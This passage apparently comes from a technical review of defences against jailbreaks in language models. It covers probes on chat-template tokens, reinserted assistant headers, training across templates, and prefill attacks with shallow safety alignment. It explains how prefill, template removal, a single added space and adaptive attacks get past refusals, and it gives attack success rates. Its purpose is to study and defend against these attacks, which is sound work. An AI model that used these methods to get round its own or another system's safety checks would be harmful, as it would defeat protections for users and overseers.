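Reversing the probe's direction $d^+$ gives $d^- = -d^+$, which points towards harm. Leong and colleagues built such a probe for every layer and every template position of Llama 3 8B, with the threshold set halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. They counted how often each probe flagged a request as harmful.

Successful jailbreaks lowered the count at every template position. With failed jailbreaks, the count at the last few positions started low, rose steeply in the middle layers and ended about where it does for a plain harmful request, whereas with successful ones it rose only slightly. The early layers fail to detect the disguised harm in both cases, and the outcome seems to depend on whether the middle layers detect it before the reply begins.

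The same difference continued into the reply, where the harm signal peaked at the first token and stayed high after a failed attack, but fell and stayed low after a successful one. Once an attack gets past the model's first assessment of harm, the model apparently does not make a second one as strong. This fits other evidence that safety training concentrates refusal in the first reply tokens.

### Moving the probe into the reply

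The defence of Leong and colleagues supplies the missing second judgement. They call it detaching the safety mechanism from the template region. It takes a probe built at a template position and applies it to each token of the reply as the model writes it. When the probe detects harm, the software changes the activation:

$$x_i^\ell \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i^\ell + \alpha\, d^{-} & \text{if } x_i^\ell \cdot d^{-} > \lambda,\\ x_i^\ell & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

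Here $x_i^\ell$ is the activation of reply token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lambda$ is the detection threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the harm direction is added. Adding this direction to a harmful reply encourages refusal because the direction represents the model's recognition of harm, and a model tends to refuse when that recognition is strong. Changing activations during generation in this way is called steering.

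The probe has to work on text unlike the text it came from. The researchers tested probes from every layer and template position on the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies, and probes from the middle layers kept fairly high accuracy. They used the best probe for each model, which came from layer 13 in Llama 3 8B ($\alpha = 1$) and layer 23 in Gemma 2 9B ($\alpha = 0.7$).

The evaluation used three jailbreaks. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, AmpleGCG is a model that writes strings to append to a request, and PAIR uses one chatbot to revise prompts that attack another. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as scored by a classifier trained to detect compliance.

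| Model | Attack | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6 | 16.2 |

These are large reductions for a method that doesn't retrain the model. But the test was easier than it looks, because the harmful replies used to choose the probe and set its threshold came from successful PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks. AIM was the only attack not used this way, and only Gemma was vulnerable to it. None of the three attacks removes the template or prefills the reply, so the defence is untested against template abuse.

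The effect on usefulness is also unknown, because Leong and colleagues measured neither over-refusal nor performance on ordinary tasks. They set the threshold using harmless replies to everyday instructions, and such replies are easy to tell from jailbroken answers. A chemistry lesson or a crime novel would be a harder test. The check also runs at every token, so small error rates add up. If the probe misfired on one harmless token in a thousand, independently each time, it would fire at least once in about 39% of 500-token replies. One misfire may not spoil a reply, but someone would have to measure how often it does. Leong and colleagues call the method a "proof-of-concept" and acknowledge that it leaves the learned shortcut in place.

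### The same tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models also have template tokens that close the reasoning and open the final answer. Three members of the same team studied these tokens in a follow-up, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). They trained a probe to predict refusal and ran it along the whole chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply at the closing tokens, just before the answer. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3 in its thinking mode showed little or no drop.

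Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads in the deeper layers. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so a prefill that skips these models' reasoning does not always help the attacker.

Training can make refusal depend less on the template. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid the template tokens from the model's attention during part of safety training and trained it to give the same safe answer. After ordinary supervised safety training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 handled harmful requests safely 12.8 percentage points less often without its template than with it. With their method, the gap was 3.6 points. Before any safety training, the gap was only 1.2 points, which suggests that safety training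 creates the dependence. However, the model was then unsafe more than half the time, so its safety rate had less room to fall.

Hiding the template reduced over-refusal only slightly. When Liu and colleagues hid the template during reinforcement learning and changed nothing else, the model refused 70.0% of harmless test requests, against 74.3% after standard training. The rate fell to 31.0% only when they added harmless examples containing the words that tend to trigger refusals.

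### Reinserting the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues started from the same observation as Leong's team but drew the opposite lesson. In training examples, refusals begin right after the assistant header, the template tokens that open the model's turn. If those tokens have become where refusal is decided, a server can trigger a new decision at any time by reinserting them.

The method, Any-Depth Alignment, has two variants. Both work as follows, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:d}$ is the first $d$ tokens of the reply and $H$ is the header.

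1. The model writes a fixed number of tokens as usual, for example 25 or 100.
2. The server makes a side copy of the generation and appends the header, so that the copy reads $x \oplus y_{1:d} \oplus H$.
3. In the *Rethinking* variant, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the server looks for a refusal in them. In the *Linear Probe* variant, the model only processes the header. The server reads the activation $h$ at one header token and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, the estimated probability that the reply is harmful, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
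4. If the check finds a refusal or harm, the server stops the reply. Rethinking sends the user the refusal that the model has just written. Otherwise the server discards the copy, and the model carries on from where it was.

The user never sees the header. Rethinking needs no training, but the probe needs its weights $w$ and $b$ fitted once. The researchers fitted them on 600,000 activations, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless replies.

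A check in the middle of a reply has an advantage over one at the start, because a jailbreak disguises the request but the harmful answer must still contain harmful content. In plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the header, harmful and harmless cases overlapped before the reply began and separated as it grew, while activations at the reply's latest token stayed mixed. Across model families, probes at the header reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out data, well above probes at the latest token. The role token was usually the best place to probe, and an inserted line break was much worse.

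That comparison is a problem for the detaching defence, which reads those reply tokens. Leong and colleagues found the tokens informative enough to separate jailbroken answers from answers to everyday instructions. That was probably an easier task than the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*, where half of the harmless material came from WildJailbreak, a collection built around jailbreaks. If the header distinguishes difficult cases better than the reply tokens do, detaching the check from the template reduces accuracy.

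### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

Unlike Leong's team, Zhang and colleagues tested their method against prefill. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length and used up to the first 2,500 tokens of its answers as the opening of other models' replies. The requests came from four public test sets. On AdvBench, 25 tokens were enough to cut the refusal rate of undefended models from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

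The linear probe caught nearly all of these replies at every depth and in every open-weight model tested. On Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of prefill, it stopped 99.7% to 100% of replies, depending on the test set, while Rethinking stopped 79.2% to 93.6%. Without a defence, the model refused at most 1.3%, and a version trained to break off harmful replies refused at most 61.3%.

Rethinking also worked on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. The researchers could not use the probe because the model's interface does not expose activations. Instead, they added another assistant message after the prefill, which made the provider's server write the header again. Refusals rose to 90% or more at all prefill depths.

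The probe's near-perfect scores on prefills should be treated with caution. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful replies used to train the probe came from a jailbroken GPT model, as did the prefills used to test it. The requests were different, but the probe may have learned to detect some of that model's style as well as the harm.

Jailbreak prompts are a better test because each model writes the harmful text itself. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over four automated attacks, first on 50 AdvBench requests and then on 100 from JailbreakBench. An attack counts as a success if none of the checks, which run every 25 tokens, stops the reply. The last column is for Granite Guardian, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier from IBM.

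| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 / 44.0 | 4.5 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 / 67.0 | 7.5 / 10.2 | 2.0 / 5.2 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 / 73.8 | 19.5 / 20.5 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 / 92.5 | 31.5 / 35.0 | 5.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 / 93.3 | 60.0 / 56.2 | 2.0 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

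Rethinking depends on how readily the model refuses on its own. It works on the Llama models but fails more than half the time on Ministral, which had little resistance to begin with. The probe does far better on Ministral, so the model evidently represents the harm internally but often doesn't refuse. The paper's headline claim of an average attack success rate below 3% holds for AdvBench. On JailbreakBench, the average over these five models is about 5%, and one attack, which appends an optimised string to the request, still succeeded 18% of the time on Qwen2.5.

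### Over-refusal and running cost

Granite Guardian let fewer attacks through than the probe in nine of the ten comparisons, but the probe causes fewer needless refusals and uses less computing. On XSTest, the set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Gemma's replies, Rethinking 6.2% and Granite Guardian 8.6%. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the probe's false-positive rate was usually close to zero and never above 1.8%.

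These figures include only the check's false alarms. Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests by itself, and Any-Depth Alignment does not reverse those refusals. Still, an extra 0.4% is small compared with the over-refusal that adversarial fine-tuning caused in the models described earlier.

A check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory regardless of the reply's length, because the server keeps its intermediate results for all earlier tokens and only has to process the header. That takes about as long as generating one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the work of generation. A separate classifier must reread the whole text, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply. Rethinking requires more computation than the probe, because twenty extra tokens at every check can increase the work of generation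 by up to 80% with checks every 25 tokens, or 20% with checks every 100.

An operator can combine a probe, which takes little compute, with a more accurate check by a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Those probes were applied to the user's input rather than an inserted header, but the same arrangement should work with a header probe.

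### What fine-tuning does to the probe

Companies often fine-tune a model after its developer has finished the safety training. Zhang and colleagues did this with ordinary instruction data, without retraining the probe. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful replies under a 100-token prefill attack after 1,000 training steps. But the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites prompts in natural language, rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. Llama 2 held up much better, with no attack succeeding more than 18% of the time.

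Fine-tuning on harmful data did less damage to Gemma's probe, and AutoDAN's best result was 20%. The researchers had trained a LoRA adapter, so they could also turn the new weights off during the check. That reduced AutoDAN's best result after ordinary fine-tuning to 38%, which is still far too high. An operator who tunes a model should probably fit a new probe afterwards and test it on jailbreaks as well as prefills, because the old probe would have looked fine on prefills alone.

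### What an attacker can still do

Both defences use the template region, but Any-Depth Alignment depends on it more. Detaching uses it only once, to find the direction of harm, and then checks the reply itself. Any-Depth Alignment works only if the signal of harm stays in the header. Training like that proposed by Liu and colleagues might therefore strengthen a model while weakening the signal that Any-Depth Alignment uses. No one seems to have combined such training with Any-Depth Alignment.

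An outside attacker cannot remove the inserted header, because the server adds it after everything the attacker has written. This is an advantage over safety that rests on the original template. The attacker can still influence the text before the header. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the check and searches for ways past it, would look for prompts that produce a useful answer the probe does not recognise as harmful, for example by splitting a task into parts that are each harmless. The attacker gets past Rethinking if the model does not refuse within 20 tokens when asked to begin a new turn, and past detaching if the reply's activations stay under the threshold $\lambda$. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can compute the activations on a private copy and optimise against them directly.

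The jailbreaks in both papers aimed to make the model comply, and nobody had optimised them to get past a probe. Google DeepMind's experience gives little reason to expect the success rates to stay low if someone did. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes enough for Google to deploy them in Gemini, but report that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Zhang's probe worked on replies five times longer than its training examples, which is encouraging, but long replies are a different problem from long documents supplied by the user.

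Some harmful text can reach the user even when the check works. A server that streams its reply may have sent up to 25 tokens, or 100 at the longer interval, before the next check stops it. Holding back each block until it passes its check would prevent this but add a short delay.

Prompt injection is mostly outside the scope of both defences. The probes detect harmful content, but an agent that follows instructions in a web page to forward a private email may write nothing that looks harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header just before an agent acts, but they did not test this.

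Users who run the model themselves can leave out both defences, since neither changes the model's weights. They can also overwrite the contents of the template region, as Leong and colleagues did in their experiment, and get harmful answers without rewording the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method for servers and closed services, where the operator controls how the model runs.

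## Safety training across several templates

People who run a model on their own machines can switch off probes and inserted headers more easily than they can remove what the model has learned, so an alternative is to change the safety training itself. Developers would train the model to respond to each request in the same way across many formats, including no format at all. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggested varying the templates during safety training. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen et al. (2026) specified what to vary: system messages, role markers, delimiters and the cue that starts the reply. Both groups left the testing to future work, and no one seems to have tested the full proposal since. Tests of parts of it have had promising results for formats that the training covers, but they provide little evidence about other formats.

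### The objective

Let $T$ be a set of templates containing the correct one, damaged versions of it, other models' templates and the empty template. Let $t(m)$ be the sequence that template $t$ makes from a request $m$. The training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\big[\log f_\theta(y_m \mid t(m))\big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is again the probability that the model assigns to a reply. The target $y_m$ is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. It depends on $m$ but not on $t$.

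This training includes harmless requests, unlike the adversarial fine-tuning in *ChatBug*, whose main runs paired broken templates only with refusals. A model can do well on refusal-only data by refusing everything that arrives in an odd format. If harmless requests arrive in the same formats and get proper answers, the format no longer predicts the right response, so the model has to judge the request itself.

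Safety training across several templates should protect against template mismatch, including mismatches caused by a provider's carelessness. It will probably do little against jailbreaks that reword the request, and nothing directly against prefill attacks unless it also includes examples in which the reply has already begun.

Safety training across several templates could even make models more vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent relies on role markers to distinguish its user's instructions from text on a web page, and a model that has learned to disregard the template might disregard those markers too. The training has to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in any format while still using role markers to decide whose instructions to follow. Lyu and colleagues recognized part of this problem, since they wanted models that tolerate some template changes but pay more attention to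 safety instructions. A smaller drawback affects people who deliberately omit the template so that a chat model will continue a document, because the model may answer the text instead.

### What one space could do in 2024

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found through a mistake in another experiment that a single space after the template could stop a model from refusing. They tested this on eight open-weight models with 100 AdvBench requests. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna 7B, from 36% to 100% on Guanaco, from 8% to 62% on ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% on Mistral. They also count Falcon and MPT as vulnerable, though the rate rose only slightly on each, from 73% to 84% and from 15% to 21%. Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 reached only 3%. The researchers scored replies using a list of refusal phrases, and the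 results matched their own reading in 74 of 80 sampled replies.

The likely cause is the tokenizer. Most tokenizers merge a space with the word after it, so a space rarely forms a token by itself. When Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers, the token after a lone space was most often a number. A model whose reply starts with a lone space therefore tends to begin a numbered list, and a reply that begins with a list of steps is unlikely to be a refusal. Llama 2 already began every reply with a space, so an extra one was not unusual for that model.

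The researchers also tried a small version of training across formats. They fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, adding a space in front of the samples for one copy. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the copy trained without spaces and 23% of the time on the copy trained with them. Other punctuation marks still worked on the second copy. Training on one small format change did not fully prepare the model for similar changes, which is a bad sign for any training set that covers only a handful of templates.

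### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues studied the fine-tuning of finished chat models for a company's own task, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once with each of five templates, and tested each resulting model with all five. Some templates lacked the control tokens, and one added a safety prompt, a system message telling the model to be helpful but safe.

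The table shows the two templates that matter most, both of which use control tokens. The last column gives the share of 400 direct harmful requests whose answers received the worst score on GPT-4's five-point scale. Figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs for fine-tuned models.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
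| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| No | No | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Yes | No | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| No | Yes | 30.0 | 1.1 |

Keeping the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave the worst result in the table, although it is the natural choice. Adding the prompt only after fine-tuning, a strategy Lyu and colleagues call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, cut harmful answers from 18.1% to 1.1% and lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this strategy gave 4.5% harmful answers, against 27.0% with the safety prompt throughout, and the mathematics scores were almost equal. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a broader set of instructions, the strategy gave 2.5% harmful answers, against 21.5% with the prompt throughout.

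Stopping the fine-tuning early did not achieve the same balance. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the training data brought harmful answers close to zero, but mainly on requests written in the same blunt style. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that began as mathematics problems and ended in a harmful request. When the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, the extra examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to these prompts from 38% to 12%. With Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, the rate was 5% without the examples and 4% with them. This test is narrow because all 100 prompts were variations on one harmful request.

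Lyu and colleagues do not claim to know why the strategy works. In their results, fine-tuning damages safety most when the model is prompted in the format used for fine-tuning, and using a different format at deployment avoids much of that damage.

That pattern suggests a drawback to training safety across templates. Pure Tuning, Safe Testing works because the model behaves differently in different templates. If a developer makes refusal consistent across templates, a customer's later fine-tuning might also weaken it in all of them, and switching templates would no longer help. This is a guess, since nobody has fine-tuned such a model for a new task and measured the result.

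### Templates in knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from both the correct next token in each example and the probabilities the teacher gives to all the alternatives. Companies use distillation to get models that run cheaply. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested how distillation affects a student that already refuses harmful requests.

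The student models had 2 to 3 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, while the teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data consisted of about 11,000 harmless instructions with answers. One version of each student was trained on this data in the model's own chat template. Another was trained on it in plain text, with the labels "Instruction" and "Response" and no control tokens.

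They then sent each model 1,600 prompts built from the HarmBench test set, first in the full chat template and then with parts of it missing. The boundary tokens in the table mark where the sequence or a turn begins or ends. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, scored by HarmBench's classifier.

| Student | Full template | No boundary tokens | No role markers | Plain-text format | Bare request |
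|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama, distilled in plain text | 29.8 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| Llama, distilled in chat template | 39.8 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, original | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemma, distilled in plain text | 14.3 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 16.1 |
| Gemma, distilled in chat template | 19.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 17.0 |
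| Qwen, original | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen, distilled in plain text | 17.8 | 36.2 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, distilled in chat template | 30.8 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 38.6 | 32.8 |

In the first row, the Llama student before any distillation gave harmful answers to about 195 of the 1,600 prompts with the full template. The number was about 262 without the boundary tokens, about 357 without the role markers, and about 571 with the bare request. The requests and the model's parameters were the same each time, so the change in format alone nearly tripled the number of harmful answers.

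Removing more of the template does not always make a model less safe. Qwen did worse without role markers (48.8%) than with no template (32.1%), and Gemma showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A developer who trains only on the full template and the bare request would therefore miss the format in which Qwen is weakest. *ChatBug* had already found that some models refuse harmful requests well in another model's template.

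In the full template, distillation in plain text did less damage than distillation in the chat template in all three families. For Qwen, plain text barely changed the attack success rate, while the chat template raised it by 13 points. The Llama figure of 29.8% for plain text looks unusually high, because two other versions of the distillation objective gave 12.6% and 12.5% in plain text, against 26.6% and 26.4% in the chat template. Plain text did less damage under all three versions.

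The students also learned less in the safer format. The researchers measured usefulness by the overlap between a student's answers and reference answers. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after distillation in plain text, and to 30.2 after distillation in the chat template. Plain-text training may have done little damage in the chat template because it changed little there. The researchers reject this explanation because the Llama student distilled in plain text was both less useful and less safe than one fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher. Their argument depends on the odd figure of 29.8%.

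The results in the plain-text format give some support to the simpler explanation. The Gemma student distilled in plain text did worse there than the one distilled in the chat template (34.8% against 27.6%), and the two Qwen students were level. Llama is an exception, but the damage tends to follow the training format, much as it did in Lyu's experiments.

The researchers also mixed the two formats. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the original Gemma complied with 16.0%. After distillation, it complied with 19.2% when all the examples were in plain text, 38.9% when half were in the chat template, and 51.4% when all were. The half-and-half mix kept nearly all the gain in usefulness. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so the experiment shows only that mixing formats does not preserve refusals by itself. It did not test the effect of including safety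 examples in both formats.

### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested an objective almost identical to the one above, but applied it to changes in wording. They start with a plain request that the model refuses and a version wrapped in jailbreak text that it answers, then train the model to give its own reply to the plain request when it sees the wrapped one. Nobody has to write the target replies, and the targets change with the developer's policy. If the model handled the plain request badly, this training would teach it to be consistently unsafe, so the researchers kept only pairs where the model had refused the plain request.

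With 830 to 1,330 such pairs per model, the training worked well against jailbreaks, including some that were not in the training data. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, 73.1% instead of 98.1%. On Gemma 3 27B, the attack success rate on the first set fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, and the share of these harmless requests answered fell less, from 97.1% to 89.4%. All the training pairs ended in refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would make this drop smaller, though they did not try it.

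The wrappers were role-play scenarios, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. All of them were inside the user's message and left the chat template intact. The method could cover templates unchanged, because a request in a broken template can serve as the wrapped version and the same request in the correct template as the plain one.

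A second method in the same paper would be harder to adapt. It trains the model to produce matching internal activations, rather than matching replies, on the two prompts, but only over the tokens that both prompts end with. If the template after the message is missing or different, the prompts may share no ending. This method was also much weaker against jailbreaks, and attacks in the first set still succeeded against Gemini 52.2% of the time.

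### The nearest test of the proposal

*DeShortcut-Align*, the 2026 method that hides the template during part of safety training, comes closest to the full proposal. In effect, its set $T$ has two members, the full template and no template. Liu and colleagues hide the template only for harmful requests in supervised training, but also for harmless ones in reinforcement learning. The target there is the model's own reply in the full template, if a judge has scored it highly, which makes this a form of consistency training.

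Liu and colleagues tested the hidden template and their added harmless requests, separately and together, on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of harmful requests the model handled safely, averaged over three test sets. The last column shows the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Safe with template | Safe without template | Harmless refused |
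|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 |
| Supervised, template hidden | 91.1 | 86.2 | 48.0 |
| Supervised, harmless requests added | 85.9 | 71.5 | 28.0 |
| Supervised, both | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, template hidden | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, harmless requests added | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 |
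| Reinforcement learning, both | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 |

As expected from the proposal, hiding the template during supervised training made the model almost 9 points safer without a template and no less safe with the full template. Its average score in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 62.1 to 60.7.

The gap between the two safety columns, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, makes the full method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, the gap shrank from 6.5 to 3.6 points because the model became less safe with the template. Without the template, it was no safer than after ordinary training. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the full supervised method left the model less safe without a template than ordinary training did (75.2% against 79.0%). In both cases, however, the model refused far fewer harmless requests, which is a valuable improvement.

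The harmless requests seem to cause this loss. When they were added alone, safety fell more without the template than with it, by 7.9 points against 1.5 in reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the model then saw every request with the template visible, so it never had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without it. The combined reinforcement-learning version includes that practice, and its safety without the template recovered to 93.4%, still below the 96.6% reached with no harmless requests added. Giving more weight to the replies with the template hidden improved safety without the template further. In reinforcement learning, five times the weight raised it from 93.4% to 97.0%, but lowered a mathematics score from 92.4 to 88.6.

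Liu and colleagues removed templates but did not damage them or swap them for others. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning has weakened it, including cases where the attack and the defence use different templates. An earlier method left Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 3.1% when both used the same template, and 46.3% when the defence used bare text instead. Results for the paper's own method varied much less, though its attack success rate also rose under that mismatch. The paper tests repairs to damaged models, so it does not show what a developer could achieve by varying the templates from the start.

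A convincing test would train a model on some formats, then measure refusal and over-refusal on formats it has never seen, including templates missing only the role markers. It would also let an attacker search for new formats after training. The only direct evidence here about unseen formats comes from Lin's copy of Vicuna, which learned to handle a space but still failed on other punctuation.

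## Training a model to refuse after its reply has begun

Training on many templates does little against prefills, which leave the template intact and supply the first words of the reply. Developers can instead train a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. On Llama 2, this cut the success rate of prefill attacks from about 50% to below 5%. But the same training made several models refuse most harmless requests that sound dangerous. People who ran the model themselves could also still get harmful continuations from it.

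### Why a prefill works

In an ordinary reply to a request $x$, the model's first token comes from the probabilities $f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. In a prefill attack, someone else fixes the first $k$ tokens, $s_{1:k}$, and the model generates only what follows. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, express this as

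$$y_{k+1} \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s_{1:k}).$$

The sequence doesn't show that someone else wrote the opening of the reply. The model is very likely to refuse a harmful $x$ alone, but much less likely to refuse once the reply begins with an agreement to help, because people who have just agreed rarely refuse in the next sentence.

The probability of a whole harmful answer $\hat y$ is a product:

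$$f_\theta(\hat y \mid x) = f_\theta(\hat y_1 \mid x) \times f_\theta(\hat y_{>1} \mid x, \hat y_1).$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.6. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.06% of the time, which looks safe in ordinary tests. Someone who supplies the first token removes the first factor, and the rate rises to 60%.

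### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that real models are close to this extreme. They call the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its reply.

Refusals begin in very similar ways. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then put such phrases at the start of replies by base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when no opening was supplied, 16.4% when the reply had to begin with "I cannot", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B's base model, the figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Base models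 have already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal, so a developer can make one look safe by training it only to start its replies with refusal phrases.

That experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. To check, the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to the same instructions. At each position $k$ of an answer, they compared the next-token predictions of the chat model and its base model:

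$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, f_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<k})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models is zero when they give every token the same probability, and it increases the more their predictions differ. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and its base model was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

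When researchers prefilled the reply of Llama 2's chat model with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Prefilling forty tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model generates itself, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has nothing to penalise at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a more general tendency of models that generate one token at a time to stay consistent with the text so far, and predicts that this tendency will cause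 weaknesses beyond prefills.

The model still represents the request as harmful after a prefill, however. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked internal signals of harmfulness and refusal through a prefill. Both weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level of a harmless request. The harm signal stayed detectable as the model continued. Their defence restores the refusal signal during generation. Any-Depth Alignment, described earlier, also makes use of the model's remaining representation of harm.

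Shallow safety is also easy to remove by fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few reply tokens. They then changed the training loss to keep predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, with little constraint on later tokens. After full training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the modified loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. This is good evidence that Llama 2's safety depends on those first tokens. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use the modified loss, but people who train on their own machines can use any loss they like.

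### Training on recovery examples

The remedy of Qi and colleagues is to supply the missing training data. A recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $\hat y$, and a refusal $y$ that follows immediately, even in the middle of a sentence. The result is not coherent English, which is why neither human writers nor the model itself would produce it. With $u$ and $v$ again standing for a harmless request and a good answer to it, the training minimises

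$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \hat y_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(v \mid u)\big].$$

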